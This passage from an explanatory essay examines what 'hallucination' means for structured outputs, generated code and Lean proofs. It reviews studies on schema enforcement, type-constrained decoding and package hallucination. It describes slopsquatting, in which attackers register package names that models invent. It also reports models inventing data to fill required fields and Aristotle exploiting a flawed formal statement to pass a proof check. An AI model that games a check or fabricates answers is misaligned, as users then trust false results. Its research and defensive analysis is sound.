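Ray does not establish why this one field went wrong so often. Enforcement probably did not impair the model's understanding of the request in general, because that should have made errors in the other fields more common too, and wrong topics nearly disappeared. The cause may be how this model and this decoding software handle numbers, but one model, one schema and 200 examples are not enough to tell. The result does show that enforcing a schema can turn right answers into wrong ones even when the model can already produce the format.

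Ray proposes letting the model solve the problem freely and imposing the schema only at the end. In a smaller experiment, four models answered 26.8% of problems correctly when the schema had room only for the answer, 36.5% when it also had a field for a short explanation, and 40.7% when they solved the problem before putting the answer into the schema. This experiment used only 20 problems from each of the five task families, and Ray treats it as a guide to design rather than proof.

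#### An older dispute

In August 2024, Tam and colleagues argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions make models reason less accurately. The makers of Outlines criticized the paper's methods in a reply, *Say What You Mean*. Both they and some people on the other side had a commercial interest in the question.

One of these was Sam Lijin of Boundary, which makes software for extracting data from a model's ordinary text. In *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence* (December 2025), he cited the 2024 paper as evidence against constrained decoding. After readers pointed out the reply, he accepted its criticism as "entirely valid" and called the 2024 paper fundamentally flawed. He kept his conclusion but based it on a narrower argument, that a model reasoning inside a JSON field must also escape every quotation mark and line break, which may interfere with its reasoning.

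Lijin's example is a receipt for 0.46 units of bananas. With OpenAI's Structured Outputs, GPT-5.2 returned a quantity of 1. When it could write freely first, it returned 0.46. Both outputs were well-typed. The comparison is not fair, though, because according to the published code, Lijin asked the model to explain its reasoning only in the free version and told it to return nothing but structured data in the other. The error could have come from the lack of reasoning rather than from the schema itself.

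Boundary's figures from a standard tool-calling benchmark show a much smaller effect. GPT-4o scored 93.63% with the company's method and 91.37% with constrained decoding, a difference of just over two points even if one takes the vendor's test at face value.

Many recent models also reason before producing the output that must fit the schema. Lijin concedes that these models can combine step-by-step reasoning with constrained decoding, but says that many cheaper, widely used models can't. A schema with no field for reasoning should do less harm to a model that reasons first. The evidence for a large constraint tax comes from very small models, so it doesn't support a general claim about structured output.

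### Required fields and missing information

Reasoning before answering does not help if the schema doesn't allow the right answer. The repair company's schema allowed only two statuses and excluded the right one by mistake. A required field also excludes the right answer when the document lacks the information, unless the schema includes a way to mark it as missing.

In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes giving GPT-5.2 an empty input and a schema for invoice data. The model returned a completed form with a date in 1970 and a value in the e-mail field that wasn't an e-mail address.

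Two details weaken the report as evidence. The developer had told the model to leave all fields at their default values if it couldn't extract anything, and 1970 is a common default date in computing, so the model may have followed that instruction. The developer also saw the problem only in OpenAI's web interface and could not reproduce it when sending the same request from a program.

The developer had marked the e-mail address field as text in e-mail format and expected the software to enforce this. Another participant replied that the model is never given the format requirement and that any text would pass. If that is correct, the output was well-typed under the checks that were applied, but not under the developer's schema. The developer could have caught this error by checking the address format in their own program, but a plausible invented address would have passed that check too.

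As a remedy, the same participant proposed a schema with two alternatives, one for the invoice data and another called "insufficient_info". The accounting program could then tell a missing invoice from a real one. A simpler version allows an empty value, or null, in each field.

Lijin doubts that this solves the problem, because a developer has to foresee what can go wrong. If the model can read only seven of the eight items on a receipt, for example, the developer must have decided in advance whether it should return the seven, return the seven plus a partial eighth, or report an error. Lijin also suspects that a model will report errors more often the more the prompt mentions them, but gives no data.

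Fixed placeholders are another option, but some look like real answers. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs models to write "#" in a required text field if the information is missing, which a program can easily recognise. But for a field with a list of allowed values, it instructs them to choose the first value. If an invoice doesn't mention a currency and the list begins with EUR, the model has to answer "EUR", which is also the correct answer for an invoice in euros, so nobody can tell the two cases apart from the output.

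Some benchmarks reward models for leaving such fields empty. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for complex documents, counts a value in a field that should be empty as a hallucination and a missing value as an omission. Another 2026 benchmark, also named *ExtractBench*, covers business documents. It gives credit for a correct null and uses the word "hallucination" only for values in blank fields. On that benchmark, a total of 421.50 for an invoice of 412.50 would lose as many points as a value in a blank field, but it would not be called a hallucination.

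### Does an "insufficient evidence" option work?

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this remedy in a controlled experiment. It gave thirteen models the same social media posts, with the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, and asked them to describe how people had reacted. Since the models couldn't see any replies, any concrete description was invented, so a simple program could score the JSON outputs.

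The models answered in three formats: free text, a schema in which every field allowed "insufficient_evidence" or null, and a schema without those options. The table gives the percentage of answers in which a model invented a reaction. Most percentages are based on 40 answers.

| Model | Free text | Schema with escape | Schema without escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
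| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction in free text. It always invented one when the schema required a reaction, and never did when a small change to the schema allowed it to answer without one, so the required field caused the error here.

GPT-5.5 is the only model that changed this dramatically, although Usman presents the change as a general effect of forms. Sonnet and most of the open-weight models already invented reactions nearly every time in free text, so the schema couldn't make them much worse. Haiku's rate fell to zero when the schema had no escape option, because it refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials.

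Allowing models to answer "insufficient_evidence" works for GPT-5.5, and Opus also gave that answer in most cases. The option largely failed for the other models. The best open-weight model still invented a reaction 60% of the time.

In these tests, Usman described the schema in the prompt but didn't enforce it with software, so Haiku and Opus could refuse in prose, which constrained decoding would have prevented. Their low rates may not carry over to enforced schemas. Usman repeated the test with constrained decoding, but only on five open-weight models. With an escape available, all five invented a reaction in all 40 trials.

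Two of the five models used the escape option, 12 times in total, but only for a field on how controversial the thread was, after inventing a sentiment, some themes and a quotation. Usman takes this as a sign that the models notice the option and avoid it when using it would mean giving no answer. That is a lot to infer from 12 cases, especially since the other three models never used the option.

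Telling the model not to guess did not reliably help either. Usman added an instruction not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no data. With the escape-free schema, GPT-5.5 still invented a reaction every time. The rate for Phi-4, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field. This part of the test had only 10 trials per model.

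A second set of inputs was 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The schema asked for the customer's sentiment, complaints and a representative quotation. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment from the list, such as "frustrated", in all 20 cases, apparently because the ticket had high priority and the customer had called before. But it never invented a quotation. It wrote "no quote available" in that field, which accepted free text, whereas the list of sentiments had no equivalent option. When the ticket included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they didn't just decline to answer regardless of the input.

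None of the Claude models invented anything about the untranscribed calls, although Sonnet had invented reactions to the posts 90% of the time. A model's behaviour with one schema is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour with another. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A type check would reject Opus's answer, which was correct, and accept an invented one such as "frustrated".

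## In code, is a hallucination what the compiler catches or what it misses?

A schema cannot verify that a customer was frustrated. Program code is easier to check because many of the things it refers to are also code. When a program calls a function, a compiler (software that translates source code into a form a machine can run) can check whether the function exists and accepts the values passed to it. If a language model invents a function, software can often detect this without any information about what the user wanted. Some developers therefore use "hallucination" only for such inventions, while several research groups use it for almost any way generated code can fail.

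### The narrow use

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, reserves "hallucination" for untrue facts that a model invents and, in code, for references to things that don't exist, such as a made-up method or library. He treats bugs as a separate issue. He argues that invented methods do little harm because anyone who runs the code gets an error straight away and can fix the code or pass the error back to the model. Coding agents, which write and run code in a loop, often do this on their own. False statements in prose produce no such error. Willison worries more about code that runs without an error but does the wrong thing, especially since neat variable names and clear type annotations can make people careless.

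Chris Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, grants all this for the sake of argument but draws a different lesson. Willison suspects that people who lose confidence in a model over an invented method haven't spent much time learning to use the model. Krycho thinks they are right to lose confidence. If a model gets something wrong that a tool could have found without running the program, he expects it to get subtler things wrong too. In a footnote he also calls "hallucination" a horribly misleading term, because it suggests that a model works differently when it is wrong than when it is right.

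Both of them want developers to distrust generated code until they have tested it. They differ on what developers can infer about the rest of the code from an obvious error, and some evidence supports Krycho's view. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 models and found that those which invented the fewest software packages also scored highest on a benchmark of code quality. But this correlation between models doesn't show that a program with an invented method is more likely to contain a hidden bug than another program by the same model.

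Willison's argument also works less well for languages such as Python, which look up a function only when the program reaches the call. If a model invents a method in code that handles a rare error, nobody may notice for months. A type checker that checks the whole program could find it before the program runs.

### A function with nothing invented in it

Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the largest whole number below *n* that divides *n* evenly. For 15 the answer is 5. A model might write this in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types:

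```typescript
function largestDivisor(n: number): number {
  for (let i = n; i > 0; i--) {
    if (n % i === 0) return i;
  }
  return 1;
}
```

The function counts down and returns the first number that divides `n` with no remainder, which it computes with `%`. For 15, it starts with `i` at 15 and returns 15, because 15 divides itself. It should have started at `n - 1`, so that it counted down from 14 and returned 5. As written, it gives a wrong answer for every whole number above 1.

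The compiler accepts the function because the variables `n` and `i` are numbers, the comparison produces the truth value that an "if" requires, and both `return` lines produce a number. Every name in the function exists and running it causes no error, so under Willison's definition this is a bug, not a hallucination.

### A model that "cannot hallucinate"

In *100% Hallucination Free LLM*, a thread on the forum of the AI platform Hugging Face, a developer claimed that their new model cannot hallucinate, "not even in theory". The model writes programs in Hyperlambda, and software verifies that every function in the program exists. If one doesn't, the model retries up to twice before the system returns an error. The developer reports that these retries raised the model's score on their own tests by almost 10 percentage points.

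The developer concedes in the same post that the model can still "hallucinate 'intent'", for example by returning rows from the wrong database. The claim is true if a hallucination is a call to a function that doesn't exist, because the check rejects every program with such a call. The developer also controls the list of permitted functions, so there is little doubt about which ones exist. But if a hallucination is any wrong answer, the wrong-database example makes the claim false. The claim is also slightly too strong under Willison's definition, which includes invented facts, because a program that calls only real functions can still contain an invented e-mail address or tax rate.

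One participant advised the developer not to worry about "semantic pushback" on the word. That is reasonable as far as the engineering goes, since nobody in the thread showed that the check fails, and a quick automatic check with retries is useful whatever the errors it removes are called. The problem is the title, because anyone who reads only that will expect the rows to come from the right database. In a later reply, the developer claimed to have eliminated "(function) hallucinations", which would have been a better title.

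*Type-Guided Constrained Decoding*, a post by a developer writing as delimitter, also presents types as the way to stop models from "hallucinating code". It then describes a stricter level, a formal specification that would require a sorting function to actually sort, and places it in research rather than production tools.

### Wider definitions in research

*CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) defines code hallucinations as programs that look correct or at least plausible but don't run as expected or don't meet the requirements. This definition includes `largestDivisor` and also programs that stop with an error, which Tian and colleagues treat as a subset of hallucinations.

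They derived their categories by running code from 17 models against test cases and sorting the failures, without using a type checker. The last column of this table adds what an ordinary type checker could be expected to find:

| Category | Subtype | What goes wrong | Can a type checker detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Data compliance | An operation gets the wrong type or an invalid value | Wrong types yes, invalid values usually not |
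| Mapping | Structure access | The code asks for a list position or dictionary key that doesn't exist | Usually not |
| Naming | Identity | A variable or property doesn't exist or has no value yet | Mostly |
| Naming | External source | The code imports a module that doesn't exist or fails to load | Mostly, if the checker can see the installed modules |
| Resource | Physical constraint | The program runs out of memory or stack space | No |
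| Resource | Computational boundary | A number gets too large, or a loop ends at the wrong point | No |
| Logic | Logic deviation | The program runs but gives the wrong result | No |
| Logic | Logic breakdown | The model repeats itself or writes gibberish | Only if this also breaks the syntax or types |

The narrow use covers little more than the naming category, which is also where a type checker works best. Even there, the checker needs a description of each library. Without one, many Python checkers accept any function name after the library's name.

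GPT-4 failed on 85.76% of the samples for logic deviation but on only 0.57% of those for external sources. Tian and colleagues chose the tasks for each subtype because many models had made that error on them, so these figures don't measure how often the errors occur in everyday programming. They show that GPT-4, a model from 2023, rarely invented modules on tasks where other models often did, but still got the logic wrong.

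Syntax errors hardly matter in either case, because code that fails is seldom malformed the way broken JSON is. Tian and colleagues report an average syntax error rate of 0.0020 across 105,958 samples from 16 models.

In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) define a code hallucination more simply, as any program that doesn't solve the problem in the prompt, whatever the cause. About 78% of the incorrect programs in their data had logical errors, and they conclude that tools which analyse code without running it are "of little help". They tested one such tool, Pylint, on Python programs by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. On three benchmarks, it scored 54.7, 52.8 and 61.2 at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. Pylint is not a full type checker, so a stricter tool might do somewhat better, but no tool can identify a wrong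 result without information about what the user asked for.

Their own method does use the request. It measures how strongly the model's attention, which links each token to earlier ones, connected the code to the prompt as the model wrote. The method scored 86.4, 81.2 and 69.2, which is far from a guarantee, and it first has to learn from programs that people have already tested.

Some definitions of code hallucination cover more than wrong answers. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) found that conflicts with the user's requirements were especially common among code hallucinations, but it also links hallucinations to code that is slow or hard to read. In Voronkova and colleagues' summary, its categories include dead code, which has no effect. A program with dead code can still return the right result every time, so under this definition a correct answer can include a hallucination.

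### What stricter checks achieve

If the narrow use of "hallucination" were enough for practical purposes, removing everything the compiler rejects would remove most failures. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) extended constrained decoding from syntax to types, so its results allow a comparison.

Their software tracks the type of every variable while the model writes. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` expects text and `num` is a number. A grammar would let the model end the call there, and CodeLlama 34B did so, producing a program that doesn't compile. The type-constrained version searches for operations that lead from a number to text and finds `.toString()`, so it allows that continuation and blocks the faulty ending. With this constraint, CodeLlama completed the program correctly.

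Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 billion to 34 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. When the models wrote programs from a description, the type constraint reduced compile errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. A perfect syntax constraint would have reduced them by only 9.0% and 4.8%. But the share of programs that passed the tests rose by an average of just 3.5% in relative terms.

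The results for Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six on HumanEval, show where the rest of the failures were. It wrote four programs for each of 159 problems, 636 in all. Converting the reported percentages into approximate numbers of programs gives:

| | Unconstrained | Type-constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 17 | 2 |
| Compiles but fails the tests | 113 | 114 |
| Passes the tests | 506 | 520 |

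Nearly all the compile errors disappeared, but the number of programs that compiled and were wrong stayed the same. These programs had already outnumbered the compile errors by more than six to one, and the type constraint had nothing to correct in them. It would not have corrected `largestDivisor` either, because the type rules allow both a semicolon and `- 1` after `let i = n`.

The constraint did help with the programs it changed. Across both benchmarks, it made 21 of Qwen's failing programs compile, and 15 of them then passed the tests. The other six still failed, but the compiler no longer reported an error. Gains were larger when the models had to repair programs that didn't compile. The share of correct results there rose by 37% on average, again in relative terms. This is to be expected, because every program in that test began with an error that the compiler had caught.

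A type rule can also make a model add missing code without determining what that code should be. The function `largestDivisor` is adapted from an example in which DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote the loop correctly but left out the last line, so the function would have returned nothing for some inputs. The constraint forced the model to add another statement, and it wrote `return 1`, though `return 7` would also have satisfied the type rules.

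These models are old, and stronger ones probably make fewer type errors on such short problems, which would leave even fewer for a type constraint to remove. The constraint may still remove many errors on harder tasks or in languages that are rarer in the training data.

#### Correcting invented names

*Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks code after a model has written it. The program converts the code into a syntax tree, a diagram of its structure in which every function call is easy to find. It then loads each library the code uses, lists the functions that exist, and compares the calls with that list. If the code calls `pd.read_exel`, which doesn't exist, the program suggests the closest real name.

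Khati and colleagues tested the method on 200 short Python programs, 161 of which contained the kind of error they were looking for. It found 141 of the 161 (87.6%) and corrected 124 (77.0%). It raised no false alarms, but with only 39 clean programs, that is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. The researchers selected the programs to contain these errors, so the figures also don't show how much of a model's everyday code the method would fix.

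The program's success depended on how much the names alone revealed. It fixed 97.9% of the missing imports, where the model had used a real function without loading its library. This is closer to an omission than an invention, but Khati and colleagues count it as a hallucination. The program fixed 70.0% of the misspelled or invented calls. Only three code samples used a real function for the wrong purpose, such as opening a CSV file with the function for Excel files. The program detected one of these and fixed none. Khati and colleagues explicitly exclude longer logical errors.

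One of the failed corrections is more troubling than an error the program missed. The model had written `np.arrya` where the task required `np.mean`, which computes an average. The program changed it to `np.array`, a real function that creates a list of numbers. The original code would have stopped with an error when run, but the correction made the name valid and so removed the only clear sign of a mistake.

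### Packages that an attacker can make real

Checking whether a function exists is at least a firm test when the list of functions is fixed, but with software packages, somebody else can change the result. A package is a bundle of code that programmers install by name from a public registry, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can add a package to either registry.

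Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples in the two languages. The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) were of packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

Many of the invented package names recurred when the prompt was repeated. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find a name that a model tends to invent, register it and upload malicious code. When a developer later follows the model's advice, the installer finds a package with that name and installs it.

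In this situation the existence check passes, although the model has made the same mistake as before. The check tests only whether the package name is registered, and the attacker has registered it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore call comparison with a list of known packages ineffective against the attack. The developer wanted a package that does a particular job, so the attacker's package is still a wrong answer even though it exists.

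Willison's argument that invented references are the least dangerous mistakes relies on the developer seeing an error message, which won't appear if someone has registered a package under the invented name. He had earlier reported a demonstration of this in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly recommended a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli", so he registered a harmless package under that name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, though some may have come from automated scanners rather than developers.

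The attack is now called "slopsquatting". Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, says that Seth Larson suggested the term in April 2025, when the two were discussing how a registry's records of failed requests could reveal the most valuable package names to take.

#### Newer measurements

The rates are lower in the strongest recent models but are not zero. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek's model, the only open one, had a rate of 4.8%, higher than the two Claude models but within the range of the commercial ones. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach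 users of several companies' products.

The comparison with 2024 is only approximate. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking each model which packages its code required, whereas Churilov extracted them from install commands and import statements. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so they may be in the newer models' training data.

It is also hard to determine which packages exist. In earlier versions of the paper, Churilov reported hallucination rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, based on a fixed list of packages. Checking the live registries and removing other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The largest correction was for valid import statements that had been counted as hallucinations. In Python, for example, `import yaml` is correct, but the package that provides it is called PyYAML, so a check that looks for a package named "yaml"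 can wrongly flag working code as a hallucination.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had a similar problem with modules that come with the language and need no package. Across eight models, some very small, the hallucination rate for Python was 32.3% if these modules counted as hallucinations and 24.7% if they didn't. Letting the models look up information before answering reduced the 24.7% rate to 11.5%.

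*PackMonitor* (2026) promises to reduce it to zero by monitoring package names while the model writes. Any such method needs a list of permitted names, so its protection depends on who can add to the list. A company can restrict its developers to packages it has reviewed, which makes the check about as firm as the one in the Hugging Face thread. If the list is the entire public registry, an attacker can add to it for free.

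So far, this seems to happen only occasionally. Churilov counted a name as invented if it didn't exist when the model wrote it, even if somebody registered it later. Of 2,282 such names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from taking them.

The models also suggested at least 23 names of malware packages that the registries had once hosted but later removed. For 13 of these names, npm keeps a placeholder, so the name passes an existence check even though there is nothing useful to install.

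## Can a strong enough type rule out wrong answers?

The types in the examples so far have been fairly weak. "Number" excludes very little, and the compiler accepted the faulty `largestDivisor`. Much stronger types exist, and some can express what a correct answer is. If a type contains only correct answers, every wrong answer is a type error, and there is little reason to distinguish hallucination from type safety. This is the best argument against the distinction, and it holds in parts of programming and mathematics.

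### From "number" to dependent types

Stronger types remove more errors, but their checkers need more information:

| Type | An error that disappears | What the checker needs besides the output |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A total written as text | The schema |
| Allowed values | "Doubloons" as a currency | A list that someone wrote in advance |
| Identifiers from the live database | A supplier number that belongs to nobody | The database as it stands when the model answers |
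| Refinement type | A total that differs from the sum of the items | The condition and a way to test or prove it |
| Dependent type | A flight table with a row missing | The input, or a value taken from it, such as the number of flights |

With a live database, the software allows only supplier numbers that exist at that moment. The model can no longer invent a supplier, but it can still choose the wrong one, for example if two suppliers have similar names. Software can restrict the variables in a program in much the same way. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that looks up each variable in a table of the variables declared so far. The table grows as the model writes, so the permitted names depend on the model's earlier output.

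A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached, such as "a number greater than 0". Conditions can also connect several values. Suppose the invoice for 412.50 euros lists two items, one for 400 euros and one for 12.50. If the type requires the total to equal the sum of the items, the software will reject a total of 421.50. The schema could not catch the swapped digits. But if the model also misreads 12.50 as 21.50, the sum is 421.50 and the output passes. The condition tests whether the numbers are consistent, and the checker would need the invoice itself to test whether they are correct.

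Maghera and colleagues enforce conditions of this kind while a model writes C programs. If the model writes `16 / num`, their decoder has to establish that `num` cannot be 0 at that point. It uses a solver, a program that tries to prove or refute logical conditions. Even a condition that is easy to write down can be hard to check, and solvers sometimes return "uncertain". The decoder can then reject the token, which may exclude a correct program, or let the model continue and check the condition later.

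A dependent type refers to a value, so it can change with the input. For example, the type could be "a list with *n* entries", where *n* is the number of flights that Hoang's travel assistant retrieved. A model that leaves out a flight cannot produce a value of this type, but it can still get a departure time wrong. If the developer also required every row to equal the retrieved record, only one table would fit the type. An ordinary program could produce that table without the model by copying the records, as it did in Hoang's more accurate version.

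Similarly, one use of Nagy and colleagues' tool forces a model to write a program equivalent to a reference program under a set of rewriting rules. Every acceptable output is then correct for its input, as long as the reference program is correct. This may help a developer who wants the same program in a different form, but not one who has no correct program to begin with.

Types have more to offer when people can describe a correct answer without already having it.

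### A function that has to sort

Sorting a list of whole numbers is a good example because it takes few words to describe. The weakest reasonable type for a sorting function is "takes a list and returns a list". A function that returns its input unchanged has this type, so the type checker accepts it even though it leaves 3, 1, 2 unsorted.

The developer could strengthen the type to "returns a sorted list". The function that returns its input unchanged would then fail the type check, but a function that always returns the empty list would pass. An empty list counts as sorted because it has no two entries in the wrong order.

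What the developer wants is a sorted rearrangement of the input. In Lean, a programming language that people also use to check mathematical proofs, the type looks like this:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) :
  { ys : List Nat // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs }
```

The input `xs` and the output `ys` are both lists of natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0. The part after the two slashes is the condition on `ys`. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` requires that no entry be greater than a later one, and `Perm` requires that `ys` be a rearrangement of `xs`.

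A rearrangement has to keep every copy of each number. A looser condition, such as "contains the same numbers", would allow a function to turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2, which is sorted but has lost one of the 2s.

This type excludes every wrong result because each input has exactly one acceptable output. The first entry of a sorted rearrangement must be the smallest number in the input, because nothing after it can be smaller. The next entry must be the smallest of the remaining numbers, and so on. Given 3, 1, 2, any function with this type must return 1, 2, 3, whatever method it uses. By default, Lean also requires a proof that the function terminates, so an endless loop does not pass.

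The drawback is that the function must return a proof together with the list, and writing the proof can take more work than writing the function. A language model can write the proof too, and nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects the proof if it is wrong. The user only has to read the type, which is two lines long, instead of the whole program.

### A proof is a value of the right type

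Lean applies the same idea to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Logicians call this principle "propositions as types". It covers the usual ways of building statements:

- A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "P(*n*) for every *n*" is a function that takes a number *n* and returns a proof of P(*n*). The type of the result depends on *n*, so this requires dependent types.
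- A false statement is a type with no values.

A very short proof in Lean might be:

```lean
theorem two_and_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement, which serves as the type. `rfl` is the proof, and it works because both sides compute to the same number. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the type has no values, so no proof can pass. Checking a proof is therefore type checking. Lean relies on false statements having no values, much as Milner's theorem relied on "wrong" belonging to no type.

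A language model looking for a proof may invent a theorem, skip a case or lose a minus sign. If the mistake breaks the proof, the type check fails and the model can try again. Lean should reject any attempted proof of a false theorem, however convincing the argument sounds in English.

The guarantee has two conditions. The kernel, the small part of Lean that performs the final check, must have no bugs that let false proofs through. And the proof must not rely on additional axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, permits only three standard axioms. It forbids `sorry`, which programmers write in place of a missing proof and Lean treats as a proof of anything.

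Open research problems benefit most from this kind of check. *FrontierMath Erdos*, a benchmark in which a model has to prove either a conjecture or its negation in Lean, explains that the alternative is to use only problems whose solution is an object that a computer can test, such as a graph. Most open problems don't fit that format because they require a proof of a general statement. Even when a problem does fit, the tests sometimes accept wrong solutions and reject right ones.

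There have been real successes. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof that resolved Erdős Problem #728, one of a large collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (January 2026), Sothanaphan translated the proof into ordinary mathematics so that more people could read it. Sothanaphan describes the problem as the first in the collection that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

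### "Hallucination-free"

When Harmonic launched Aristotle as an app in July 2025, its press release called the system "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free" and said that the company's approach "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations". Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* attributes this to Lean, which Aristotle uses to verify its responses.

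Harmonic's promise to remove hallucinations with types is the best supported of its kind. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Harmonic translated the problems into Lean, and Lean checked Aristotle's solutions. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* reports that the company published the complete proofs and claims a "machine-checkable guarantee of correctness". This guarantee is much stronger than the one in the Hugging Face thread because it covers every step of the reasoning, not just the function names.

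But it covers only the proof of the formal statement. In cod1r's thread *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a participant who claimed to work at Harmonic described the position accurately: once a proof is in Lean, there is no doubt that it is correct, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". The slogan leaves out this assumption, which matters more outside mathematics competitions, because competition problems are short and everyone can read them. Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* says that the same architecture supports "code generation that doesn't require human verification", but somebody still has to verify that the specification describes the program the user wants.

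Some systems also write the formal statement themselves. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give Axiom Math's system a problem in ordinary language, and the model translates it into Lean before developing a proof. The type checker then checks the proof against the model's own translation. If nobody reads the translation, a mistake in it can make a valid proof a wrong answer to the original problem. Axiom's journal articles have human authors, who had the opportunity to compare the translation with the original.

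### When the formal statement is not what anyone meant

The type for `sort` requires the smallest number to come first. If the user wanted the largest first, every function with this type gives a wrong answer for any list with at least two different numbers, even though its proof is valid. Anyone who understands the type can notice this mistake quickly. Many other mistakes are harder to see because familiar symbols behave in unfamiliar ways in Lean.

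In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers because the type contains no negative numbers. Division by zero also gives 0, since a Lean function must return a value for every input. These conventions are convenient for proofs but can change what a statement means. Suppose a company defines a customer's balance as charges minus credits and uses natural numbers for both. A customer with 3 euros in charges and 5 euros in credits has a balance of 0, which omits the 2 euros the company owes. A developer could still correctly prove in Lean that the program always computes charges minus credits, even though the balance leaves out that debt.

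*Formal Conjectures* describes a problem that asks for the value of 1 / 2 * 2 without specifying a type, so a model can answer either 0 or 1. In the natural numbers, 1 / 2 rounds down to 0, and doubling that gives 0. In the fractions, the result is 1. Lean settles on a type only after it has examined both sides of the equation, so the model's answer can change what the expression means. Declaring the type of the answer in advance fixes this.

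#### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove Erdős problem 124, which concerns writing whole numbers as sums of powers. He took the formal statement from the *Formal Conjectures* collection. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether the result was important. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm that the formal statement was right.

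The statement contained a mistake, an unintended extra assumption. An unneeded assumption can make a theorem too weak, but this one did no harm because Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

The wording of the problem mattered more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, explained in the same discussion that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof did not appear to apply to the harder one, which was the version in the original 1996 paper. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them, and a known theorem solves the weaker version that resulted. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind and written it down incorrectly.

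Whether Aristotle's answer was wrong depends on the question. It was a correct proof of an easier version that Erdős had really asked, as Bloom confirmed, but it did not settle whether the original conjecture was true. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) fairly called it a proof of "a variant" of the problem. Lean accepts the proof whichever version was intended, because the kernel checks a proof against the statement it receives and has no access to the 1996 paper.

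Problem 480 is a clearer failure. Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement. The mathematician John Baez pointed this out when he corrected an earlier post about AI companies and Erdős problems. The proof passed the type check but did not solve the problem Erdős posed.

#### How often this happens

*Formal Conjectures* gives two sets of figures on such mismatches. Contributors have corrected 291 of them in the collection so far:

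| Origin of the mismatch | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 9 | Misplaced parentheses |
| Behaviour of Lean's types and operations | 103 | 3 − 5 = 0 |
| Misrepresentation of the source | 140 | A missing condition |
| Convention that the source takes for granted | 23 | A question meant only for large numbers |
| Error in repeating the problem | 15 | "Equal to" instead of "at most" |
| Mathematical error in the source | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

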